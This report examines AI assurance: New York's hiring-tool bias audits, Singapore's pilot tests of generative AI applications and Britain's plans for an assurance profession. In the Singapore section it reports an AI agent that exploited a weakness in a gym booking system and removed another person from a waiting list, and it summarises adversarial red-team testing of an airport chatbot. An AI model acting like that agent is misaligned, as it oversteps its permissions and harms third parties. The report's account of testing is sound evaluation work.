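Here "selected" and "applicants" count only members of the group whose race is known. Suppose a tool selected 54 of 200 Black applicants and 60 of 200 white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 are Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants falls to 54 / 250 = 21.6%, and the ratio falls to 0.72. If all 50 are Black and the tool selected them all, the ratio rises to 1.39.

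By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Even 28% is too high for anyone to be reassured by a published ratio of 0.85 without also checking the number of unknowns.

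The data behind an audit may also have little to do with the employer that publishes it. The rules permit employers that use the same tool to pool their data, and the summary often doesn't show how much came from each. Some employers' audits, all by DCI Consulting Group, contained identical results, which may simply reflect pooling. About a sixth of the reports relied on test data. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores provided no information about the tool.

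Auditors noticed some of these problems themselves. They told Groves and colleagues that they had trouble getting data, and worried that the room for interpretation would let employers choose favourable data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino developed similar concerns about data reliability and the choice of metrics while building software to automate these audits at their firm, Eticas (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025).

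### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read policies and complaint records, and made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline. Three quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but had not looked into why it received so few.

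The Comptroller's staff then repeated the department's review of 32 companies with published audits. The department had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and the way companies had published the results. Nobody has proved these violations. The department could have used its formal workbook for such reviews and consulted the city's technology office, but it did neither. All 32 companies came from lists compiled at Cornell and the ACLU, so the review covered only employers that had published audits and can't show how many others should have.

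Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe the department's response. They work for DCI, the audit firm with the duplicated results, which has an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve how it handles complaints, check that audits are repeated every year, use technical experts, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Those refusals leave the main gap open, because applicants rejected by a hidden tool don't know they have anything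 to complain about.

### What changed in 2026

The city has strengthened the department more than it has changed the audits. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner early in the year. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, reports a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, which would help with complex, data-dependent investigations. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech that autumn, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

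The one new local law on the subject, New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect the city's own employees. It doesn't amend Local Law 144, and it sets no deadline for finishing the study. In August, Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still singled out the Comptroller's audit as the New York development employers should know about. More staff could make the existing duties harder to ignore, but the auditors would still calculate the same ratio.

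### What a good ratio leaves out

The impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool can identify good employees. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 30 in each group would do the job well. A tool that picks 30 men and 30 women at random gets a perfect ratio of 1.00, but only about 18 of the 60 people it picks would do the job well. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions an AI interview app that scored a reporter 6 out of 9 for English competence after she answered entirely in German. If the app made this mistake equally often for every group, a bias audit would not detect it.

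The required groups also cover only sex, race and ethnicity, not age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this partly to industry lobbying, citing Groves and colleagues' analysis of public comments on the rules. Yet the first American settlement over algorithmic hiring bias concerned age. In 2023, iTutorGroup paid $365,000 after the federal employment agency alleged that its software automatically rejected older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit of that software could have shown equal ratios for men and women of every race. Disability is harder to add because disabilities vary so widely that a single selection rate would provide little information about any of them, and many applicants would prefer not to disclose one.

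The audit also doesn't examine whether the employer benefits from the tool. That would require comparing the time saved and the quality of the people hired with the licence fee, the cost of the audit and any legal liability. An applicant who reads that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 can't tell whether a human recruiter would treat them better or worse, because no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters.

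### The case for a narrow measure

Still, a small, fixed calculation like the impact ratio has the advantage of not needing a test oracle. To find the gap in wrong refusals at the invented bank, an assessor had to know which refused applicants would have repaid, but the impact ratio can be calculated from the decisions alone. The bank approved 790 of 900 majority applicants (87.8%) and 50 of 100 minority applicants (50%), which gives a ratio of 0.57. This crude measure would have flagged the model using data that any bank has.

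Outsiders can also check the arithmetic without access to the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found tables in which the selection rate didn't equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants. They could also combine results from 11 auditors into one dataset, which nobody could do with the maturity grades of Kim and colleagues because those grades depend too much on each assessor's judgment.

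But the city has not made full use of these advantages. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the rule requires. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, for example when the group with the highest rate was very small. Results are hard to compare over time because employers often replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, and many audits don't identify the version of the tool.

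Most of these faults could be fixed easily without broadening the measure. Gerchick and colleagues propose a public repository run by the enforcing agency, a standard file format, version numbers, and a duty to keep old audits online. Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum acceptable ratio, even if the number is arbitrary. A minimum would give employers another reason to claim that the law doesn't cover them, so it would work only if they lost most of their discretion over whether it does. Wright and colleagues consider that change the most important. They would apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result.

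## Singapore's tests of deployed generative AI applications

New York's law prescribes one calculation for one kind of tool, but there was no agreed equivalent for applications built on large language models (LLMs), which can invent facts, leak data or give offence as well as treat groups unequally. In February 2025 Singapore's media and communications regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and its non-profit AI-testing subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn from practice how to test such applications. The pilot paired organisations that had deployed a generative AI application with outside firms that specialise in testing.

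### Seventeen applications and sixteen testers

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 deployers and 16 testing firms. About half of these organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other jurisdictions. They represented about ten industries, including banking, insurance, health care and software. Of the 17 applications tested, twelve served staff and five served customers or the public. Sixteen were in use, though seven were in beta or open only to selected users.

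Some deployers and testers paired up on their own, and the foundation matched the rest. The tester could not be the organisation that had built or deployed the application. The tester also had to run technical tests on the application itself, so reviewing only paperwork or the underlying model did not qualify.

The foundation does not say who paid for the pilot's tests. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), a guide to the programme that followed, says testers may have worked for free in the pilot and may now want paying customers, so some testers probably bore their own costs. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, which stayed with the deployer and the tester.

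### Why a model's benchmark score was not enough

A benchmark puts the same questions to every model and compares the answers with a fixed key or set of criteria. This helps a company choose a model, but the deployers in the pilot had narrower questions, including two that no public leaderboard covers. Standard Chartered, a bank, wanted to know whether draft emails to wealthy clients complied with the rules on investment advice. Fourtitude, which supplies a chatbot to Malaysian public agencies and utilities, wanted to know whether the chatbot's answers might offend religious or racial sensitivities in Malaysia.

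An application also has more parts that can fail than an LLM alone. The assistant at Singapore's Changi Airport filters each question, looks up information, writes a reply with an LLM and checks the reply before sending it. A benchmark of the LLM would test only the third of these four steps. If each step worked 98% of the time and failed independently of the others, all four would work about 92% of the time (0.98⁴).

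Testers used ready-made benchmarks in only five of the 17 cases, for general risks such as toxic content or insecure code. More often they wrote questions for the particular application, simulated unusual situations, or tried to provoke failures. Thirteen of the 17 deployers had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Most testers ended up with a few hundred test cases, and many pairs of deployers and testers spent 50 to 100 hours in total.

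Testers also had to choose metrics carefully, because one name can cover different measures. "Faithfulness" can mean that the source supports everything in an answer, or only that the source doesn't contradict it. An invented detail that the source never mentions fails the first test but passes the second. The choice was easier for Fairly, which tested a hiring tool and could use impact ratios by sex and race like those in New York's audits.

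### A summariser for colonoscopy reports

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital, had built an application that reads the reports on a patient's colonoscopy and tissue samples. It extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up according to American guidelines. The hospital worried that the application would get facts wrong or give advice that departed from the guidelines. It also doubted its scoring method, an off-the-shelf metric for summaries. Such a metric may give every fact equal weight, even though a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

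AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a consulting firm, worked with the hospital to replace the single score with separate checks. The hospital and its medical experts supplied the correct facts and recommendations for about 100 past reports. SoftServe then used Python scripts to check four things:

1. whether the application's facts matched the experts' facts;
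2. whether its recommendation matched the experts' recommendation;
3. whether the facts were consistent with one another (a patient with no adenomas, a type of polyp, cannot have a largest adenoma);
4. whether the recommendation followed from the extracted facts under the guidelines, which SoftServe had written out as fixed rules.

The most useful finding, from comparing the first two checks, was that the recommendation was sometimes right even though the facts were wrong. Suppose the rule is to call patients back early if they have five or more polyps, or any polyp of at least 10 millimetres. If a patient has six polyps, one of them 12 millimetres wide, and the application counts only three, its advice is still right because of the large polyp. A tester who looked only at the advice would miss the counting error, but the same error would lead to wrong advice for a patient whose six polyps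 are all small.

SoftServe also found that some recommendations had no clear rationale in the guidelines and that its own rules had left out a few unusual cases, so the test oracle needed testing too. The case study also reports that extracting facts one at a time was significantly more accurate than asking for all eight at once. This finding deserves less weight because the facts extracted one at a time were the reference answers, so the comparison was almost certain to favor that method.

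The hospital and SoftServe kept the error rates confidential. They spent about 30 hours on the tests and acknowledge that 100 documents cannot capture the variety of real reports. Even if the application had made no errors on 100 reports, its true error rate could still have been almost 3%.

Other testers had less access to intermediate steps. Verify AI tested an insurer's road safety chatbot and could see only its final answers, so it had difficulty finding out why the chatbot hallucinated (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). A chatbot may hallucinate because it retrieves the wrong document or misreads the right one, and the developer has to fix these faults in different places.

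### Two kinds of test for an airport assistant

Changi Airport's assistant, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about subjects such as check-in, transit and shops. Its operator, Changi Airport Group, was concerned about users' safety, public trust and its own reputation. The company worked with two testers, and AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes their methods.

| | PRISM Eval | Guardrails AI |
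|---|---|---|
| Risks | Harmful content in six categories, including hate, manipulation and illegal activities | Hallucination, toxic language and refusing legitimate questions |
| Test cases | About 27,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, refined in light of earlier replies | About 100 simulated conversations per topic, based on the airport's own information |
| Scoring | An LLM judge with a scale from −2 to +4 | Three automated judges, with human review of a sample |

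PRISM Eval's prompts measure how hard it is to make AskMax misbehave, as the average number of steps an attack needs. They don't show how often an ordinary traveller will get a bad answer, because ordinary travellers don't write such prompts. Guardrails AI's conversations give a better indication of how often this happens, if the simulated travellers resemble real ones.

The foundation calls 100 conversations per topic statistically robust. That is fair for common failures, since the margin of error is about 6 percentage points if 10 of the 100 go wrong. The sample is far too small for rare failures, and one of the testers, Guardrails AI co-founder Safeer Mohiuddin, underestimated how many prompts they require. He writes in the pilot's main report that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. If the prompts are independent, the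 probability of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 is only 63%, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts.

There was also no accepted pass mark for a public-service chatbot, so the airport judged the results by its internal expectations. PRISM Eval compared AskMax with models on its own leaderboard, but the comparison was only a rough guide because those models lack AskMax's filters and its store of airport information. The case study gives no failure rates, but it reports that Guardrails AI changed its priorities halfway through, after seeing patterns in the simulated conversations.

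The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) has since suggested two ways to set a threshold. For failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, the developer fixes every instance found in testing, then tests again. For other failures, evaluators compare the system with its previous version, human performance or similar systems. The second approach would suit AskMax because the airport could compare each new version with the one before it.

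### Using a language model as a judge

Reading thousands of conversations by hand would have taken too long, so testers used an LLM as a judge in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases (the pilot report's text and table give different counts). The tester gives the judge the question, the application's reply and a rubric (a written standard for scoring). Sometimes the tester adds a correct answer or examples of acceptable ones.

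PRISM Eval's rubric runs from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for a fully compliant reply with detailed harmful information. A score of 3 or more counts as a failure by the chatbot. To detect hallucinations, Guardrails AI's judge checks each claim in a reply against the airport's information. Stanford's assessors also checked ChatEHR's summaries claim by claim. A person can verify the answer to a narrow question, such as "does this page support this claim?", more easily than a general quality score.

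The tester then compares the judge with people. Suppose experts label 200 replies and find 20 bad ones. The judge flags 16 of these, along with 18 of the 180 good replies. It agrees with the experts on 89% of the replies, but a judge that approved everything would manage 90%, much like a sepsis alarm that never goes off. The tester therefore needs the judge's sensitivity (s, here 80%) and the share of good replies that it flags wrongly (f, here 10%). If the judge then flags a share r of a much larger set, the estimated true failure rate is

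p = (r − f) / (s − f)

If the judge flags 13.5% of the larger set, the estimated failure rate is 0.035 / 0.70 = 5%. Without this correction, the tester would report almost three times as many failures. The correction works only if the labelled sample resembles the larger set. The 80% detection rate is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 18 points, because it is based on only 20 bad replies.

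At the airport, Guardrails AI and Changi Airport Group adjusted the judges in three or four rounds to match agreed criteria. Reviewers then checked a sample balanced by topic. The published account doesn't include the rate of agreement, so outsiders can't make this correction.

The choice of replies to check matters as much as their number. In the test of the Malaysian chatbot, described in AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025), experts reviewed only high-risk replies with low automated scores. They could therefore find replies that were scored too low, but not offensive replies that received good scores, which are the more dangerous mistake. Reviewing a random sample of the replies that passed would have helped to find those.

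Judges also have biases. Leigh Bates, a partner at the accounting firm PwC, warns in the pilot report that a judge may be biased if it uses the same model as the application, or one from the same family. PwC had not observed this in its own assessments, though it also sells testing based on such judges. Singapore AISI adds that judges can give different verdicts on different runs, and advises evaluators to stress-test them and not to use them by default. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. That task is much harder than checking a claim about an airport's opening hours, so a judge's accuracy on one task is poor evidence of its accuracy on another.

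The hospital largely avoided the problem because it could use fixed rules to compare eight facts with a reference. Rules are also cheaper and easier to explain, but they are of little use for deciding whether a reply is insulting.

### From the pilot to the Starter Kit and sandbox

IMDA turned the lessons into voluntary guidance, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). It opened a draft for consultation in May 2025 and published version 1.0 in January 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The draft covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The foundation offers open-source software, Moonshot, to help run the tests.

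In October 2026 IMDA added a kit for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to book a gym class, but found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. This agent could have passed a test that checked only whether the user got a place. The new kit therefore also covers which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions.

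The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, continued to pair deployers with testers. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), still listed it as ongoing in May 2026. By then it had tested 30 applications, according to The Edge Singapore. That figure probably includes the pilot, since AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. The 2026 cases include a legal search tool, a chatbot for children and agents for financial accounting.

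The sandbox keeps most of the pilot's terms. Participants publish their methods, but the results stay confidential unless participants agree to share them with a regulator. The sandbox does not certify applications. Testers may charge fees, and in 2025 IMDA and the foundation were working on a subsidy that would cover part of the fees and be paid to the deployer.

### Accreditation without a test of independence

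Companies that wanted an outside tester still had no easy way to tell which firms were qualified. The foundation announced an accreditation scheme in May 2026 to help them, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). On 14 October it named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five are also listed among the pilot's testers. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that accreditation covers specific testing skills and doesn't mean a firm can test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

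Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists the criteria: technical competence measured against guidelines such as the Starter Kit, a relevant track record, a commitment to do business in Singapore, sound finances, operational capacity, and services that match what the firm advertises. The criteria do not include independence from clients, so the scheme is narrower than accreditation in the usual sense, which also covers impartiality.

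The pilot can't fill that gap, because it was a weak test of the testers' independence. The deployers volunteered, decided which risks mattered most and controlled access to their systems. They had no certificate to lose, and bad results did not become public. The testers had reason to please the deployers, since the foundation presented the programme as a way to meet customers. A tester proves its independence by reporting something that a client wants to hide, and outsiders could not have seen that happen here. None of this suggests that any tester softened its findings.

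If two firms tested the same application for the same risk, the results would reveal some differences in competence or leniency. The pilot did not publish such a comparison, and AskMax's two testers looked mostly at different risks. Participants asked for standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and adversarial testing of generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

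## Rules for certifiers and Britain's plan for an AI assurance profession

Singapore accredits testing firms for their skills but doesn't check whether they are independent of their clients. An older system, which companies already use for certificates in fields such as information security, assesses certifiers on both skill and independence. ISO and IEC extended it to AI in 2025. The British government considered building on that system the same year but decided to start by helping to create a profession of AI assessors instead.

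### The chain behind a certificate

Suppose the invented bank wants a certificate for the way it manages AI. The standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, which dates from December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation governs the AI it develops, provides or uses. These cover matters such as who is responsible for what, how the organisation assesses risks, and how it monitors its systems. Four bodies stand behind the certificate:

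| Body | What it does | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Writes the requirements | ISO and IEC |
| Certified organisation | Runs a management system that meets them | The bank |
| Certification body | Audits the organisation and issues the certificate | A company that the bank chooses and pays |
| Accreditation body | Checks that the certification body is competent, impartial and consistent | UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service |

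The bank's customers have probably never heard of the certification body. If UKAS has accredited it, they only need to trust UKAS. But a certification body can also work without accreditation, and then its certificates are worth no more than its own reputation. (For some products, EU law requires a certifier that a government has designated, known as a notified body.)

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to the organisation and doesn't show that any of its products is accurate, fair or worth the money. The bank could earn one even if its loan model is unfair to the minority group. A supplier that advertises a product as "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" is making a claim the certificate can't support.

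Some auditors doubt that the certificate reveals much about the organisation either. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports a common complaint that such standards cover whether a process exists, not how well the organisation carries it out. One auditor said that a company could meet some of the criteria by doing very little or an enormous amount.

### Who may certify

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. BSI, the British standards body, published it in July 2025. It covers auditors' skills, independence, confidentiality and the audit process, according to *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), an article by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. UKAS can use the standard to decide whether to accredit a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001.

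The AI standard adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Under the general standard, a certifier may not sell consultancy on management systems, because it could end up auditing its own advice. It must also work out how much time each client's audit needs and record its reasons, because certifiers could otherwise undercut one another by offering shorter audits. The biggest change for AI is in the competence an audit team needs.

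BSI (2025) presents the new standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It says that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and that many of them also develop AI, which raises concerns about their independence and rigour. A developer that assesses AI may be judging a competitor, a customer, or methods it also sells.

The standard addresses only a small part of that concern. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of tech policy and a member of BSI's AI committee, points out that it applies only to audits of management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, and not to AI audits in general, "as can sometimes be assumed". It doesn't cover a developer that sells bias audits or tests chatbots. Where the standard does apply, the company being certified still chooses and pays the certifier.

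BSI also has a commercial interest, because it sells the standard and certifies companies, including KPMG Australia, to ISO/IEC 42001. It cites its own survey, in which 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. However, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system and doesn't validate its tools.

### The market in the government's account

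In September 2025 DSIT, the British government's department for science and technology, set out its plan in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. The roadmap values the British AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024, measured by gross value added, and estimates that the sector employs 12,500 people. It says this market is bigger, relative to the size of the economy, than those of the US, Germany and France.

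The figures for the industry's size and growth are inconsistent. The roadmap's foreword gives a count of more than 524 companies, while its introduction gives an estimate of 161 assurance firms, and the roadmap doesn't reconcile the two. Groves and colleagues cite a count of more than 500 companies, of which only about 80 specialise in AI assurance. The roadmap also forecasts that the market will exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, about nineteen times its 2024 value, if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* reports that forecast alongside a statement by a director of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, that the market could grow six-fold over the next decade.

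The roadmap is more convincing on what is wrong with the market. It names four barriers:

- Quality: buyers can't easily tell a good assessor from a bad one. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of them. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.
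- Skills: firms struggle to find people who know enough about machine learning, law, governance and standards, and nobody has settled which combination an assessor needs.
- Information: clients hold back training data and other details for commercial reasons, or haven't recorded them in a usable form. Some fear giving away more than the assessor needs.
- Innovation: assessors see little of how developers build new systems, so they find it hard to devise tests for them, and investors have little reason to pay for the work.

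### People, processes or firms

The government considered three ways to improve quality. It left the certification of AI products out of its review.

| Option | What somebody would check | Main difficulty, according to the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | An assessor's knowledge, skills and conduct | Depends on training and agreed skills that don't yet exist |
| Certify processes | A procedure, such as a bias audit or a performance test | Slow, costly and hard to update |
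| Accredit firms | Whether an organisation works competently, impartially and consistently | Few standards to accredit against, and very varied services |

One argument against certifying processes is that it can be slow and expensive. In a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying cybersecurity products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms didn't take part because of the cost. AI assessors also combine procedures differently for each client, so a certificate for one procedure would cover only part of a job. Certifying a procedure could also give the impression that experts agree on it when they don't.

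In September 2025 UKAS was already piloting accreditation for bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. But accreditors need a standard for each service, and most AI assurance services don't have one.

The government therefore chose certification for individual practitioners. This would let firms show clients that their staff are qualified, and newcomers would know what to study. The government's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which defines what a competent practitioner can do and recognises specialisms within cyber security. The roadmap suggests that auditing could be a useful place to start, partly because it is relatively mature.

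This choice is reasonable, but it has the same problem that ruled out the other two. An examiner, like an accreditor, has to know what good practice is. The roadmap more or less acknowledges this when it calls an immediate professional regulator premature and asks for "building blocks" first. Singapore instead accredited firms straight away, using guidelines it had written itself, which gave buyers a list of names sooner.

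### What has happened to the plan

In the roadmap, the government promised a consortium to prepare the profession, a skills framework, a map of the information assessors need, and an £11 million innovation fund. That government left office in July 2026.

| Promise | Position by the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consortium | Began work in June 2026, for an initial year |
| Voluntary code of ethics | Due in the consortium's first year |
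| Skills and competencies framework | Due in the consortium's first year |
| Map of information needs | Due in the consortium's first year |
| £11 million fund, with applications from spring 2026 | £10.5 million contract for a measurement centre |
| Certification or registration of assessors | To follow the code and framework; no date |

BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium. The other founding members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute, two independent experts and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. The role of techUK, a trade association, is to run an advisory group of companies that build, buy and use AI, according to its *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium will also recommend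 data standards and ways to make British qualifications work abroad. A professional register is "a likely mechanism" for showing that someone follows the code.

Most of the money appears to have gone to one organisation. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement, which NPL runs and describes as a cornerstone of the innovation fund. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, puts the investment at £10.5 million. Procurement notices on Find a Tender show that NPL received a four-year contract from April 2026 by direct award, meaning that no other supplier could bid. The centre is to develop evaluation methods, especially for highly capable systems, and help companies validate new assurance products (Find a Tender, 2026). If the contract came out of the original £11 million, it left about £500,000 for the open round of applications.

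Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, as Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026) reported. Two days later his government announced that it would divide DSIT's work among other departments. The UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists AI strategy and the AI Security Institute as moving to the Cabinet Office but doesn't mention AI assurance. In *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, Penketh, head of policy development at BCS, wrote that BCS was still waiting to hear which department would be responsible for the consortium. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who had announced the consortium, kept the AI brief and gained a seat at cabinet meetings.

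Britain is still carrying out the plan. In September the new measurement centre asked for evidence on which testing problems it should tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). On 30 November Buckley (2026), in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, called delivery of the roadmap "well underway", though Buckley works for techUK, which is delivering part of it. The contract with NPL runs until 2030 and the consortium is at work, but the plan's main products aren't due until about June 2027.

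### Fifteen practitioners on their own field

*Going pro?* appeared two months before the roadmap and is a good guide to the difficulties the consortium faces. Groves, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, and Winecoff and Bogen, of CDT, interviewed 15 people between November 2024 and February 2025, including auditors, model evaluators, standards experts, and people who sell training or certification.

The interviewees agreed that AI assurance should check whether claims about a system, or about the organisation behind it, are true, but they disagreed about nearly everything more specific. People from financial services wanted to reserve the word "audit" for work with set standards and consequences, while others used it as a convenient term for whatever they sold. One interviewee said the methods for evaluating AI agents and those for existing generative models are "80% non-overlapping".

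Groves and colleagues conclude that a profession needs an agreed scope, competencies and core practices. It also needs standards precise enough for two assessors to apply in the same way, yet flexible enough to use in both a hospital and a bank. Interviewees wanted a government or a national accreditor to back the certificates. Two wanted regulators to be able to act against assessors who break professional norms.

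A profession also needs demand for its services. Interviewees overwhelmingly named regulation and market forces as the main drivers of a profession, but most were wary of relying on regulation while governments were moving towards deregulation. Market pressure comes from customers, investors and insurers who want evidence that a company's AI is safe to use or back. Groves and colleagues recommend that assessors show clients how an assessment supports sales as well as accountability, but warn that some risks to the public have no effect on a client's short-term success. Assessors who depend on commercial demand therefore have a reason to leave those risks until last.

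Interviewees also disagreed about who should do the certifying, and many proposed their own organisation. In the consortium, BCS and BSI have relevant experience, but each could likewise gain business from the result. BCS maintains a professional register and leads the group that will decide whether assessors need one. BSI sells standards and certificates and is helping to define the skills assessors need.

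Groves and colleagues recruited practitioners and experts, not people affected by AI decisions. They acknowledge that their evidence is partial and that interviewees' incentives may conflict. One interviewee said that audited AI performs better, but the study has no data to check this.

### Skills for a team

The interviewees said an assessment needs technical, legal, and risk management knowledge. ICAEW's list also includes auditing, ethics, and knowledge of the client and its industry. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the roadmap found that all auditors need to understand risks, regulation, and the sector they work in, and to be able to judge a system's effects on society. Auditors who examine governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who test systems need a deeper knowledge of how complex AI works.

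Hardly anyone is expert in all of this, so Groves and colleagues favour teams of specialists over generalists. At the invented bank, a data scientist would split the refusals by group and work out whether the gap could be due to chance. A lawyer would know whether a gap of that size breaks the law, and a lending specialist might realise that nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid. An expert on how discrimination works in practice might suggest other groups to check. As one auditor put it, "You cannot code for a world you don't understand." Someone with experience in risk management would find out who can suspend the model.

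The specialists also have to understand one another. The lawyer must turn a legal duty into something the data scientist can measure, and the data scientist must explain what a margin of error means for the legal conclusion. Groves and colleagues count this translation as a separate skill. They also warn that small firms may not be able to afford so many specialists.

This is a problem for the British plan, because if a competent assessment depends on the team, certifying each member doesn't show that the team is competent. Groves and colleagues mention in passing that a firm seeking accreditation might have to show that its staff have all the skills between them. Certifying people and accrediting firms would therefore work better than doing either alone.

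### What existing credentials test

Several organisations already certify individuals. In 2025 ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, introduced its Advanced in AI Audit certificate for people who already held a recognised audit qualification, such as its own CISA. The exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) set no such entry requirement for its AI governance certificate. Its exam concentrates on how AI works, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how to govern its development and use. ForHumanity and BABL AI also train and certify AI auditors.

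These certificates are hard to compare because they are meant for different jobs. ISACA's certificate adds AI to what an auditor already knows. The IAPP's course, according to Groves and colleagues, is tailored to people who manage AI inside an organisation, who need different skills from an outside assessor checking that organisation's claims. A buyer who sees "certified in AI" on a CV may not know which job the certificate is for. One interviewee who works in assurance said that some certificates "just look nice", while others imply real ability, and that it's hard to tell which are which.

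An exam on governance also leaves out much of what an assessor does. Assessors told the Turing researchers that they rely on in-house training because suitable courses are expensive and few are of practical use. "There's no university course for this," says a practitioner in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from*. In the same article, Dan Howl of BCS argues for a basic grasp of statistics, including Bayesian probability. Statistics would be a good place to start, since one tester in Singapore's pilot underestimated by a factor of about nine the number of prompts needed to catch a rare failure.

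Groves and colleagues recommend modular certificates, with separate tracks for technical testing, risk management and law, and different levels for beginners and experienced assessors. Privacy specialists can already take a general certificate and add one in health care later. Modules would also let a client see which parts of an assessment each team member is qualified to do.

### Whether to license assessors

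Registration can be voluntary, as the consortium plans, or a legal condition of doing the work, as it is for doctors. BCS favours compulsory registration and wants it to cover AI practitioners in general, not only assessors. The Engineering Council reports that in a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults for BCS, 82% said that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards. Half said that an independent body "such as BCS" should uphold the standards. People can easily agree with such questions when the wording leaves out costs.

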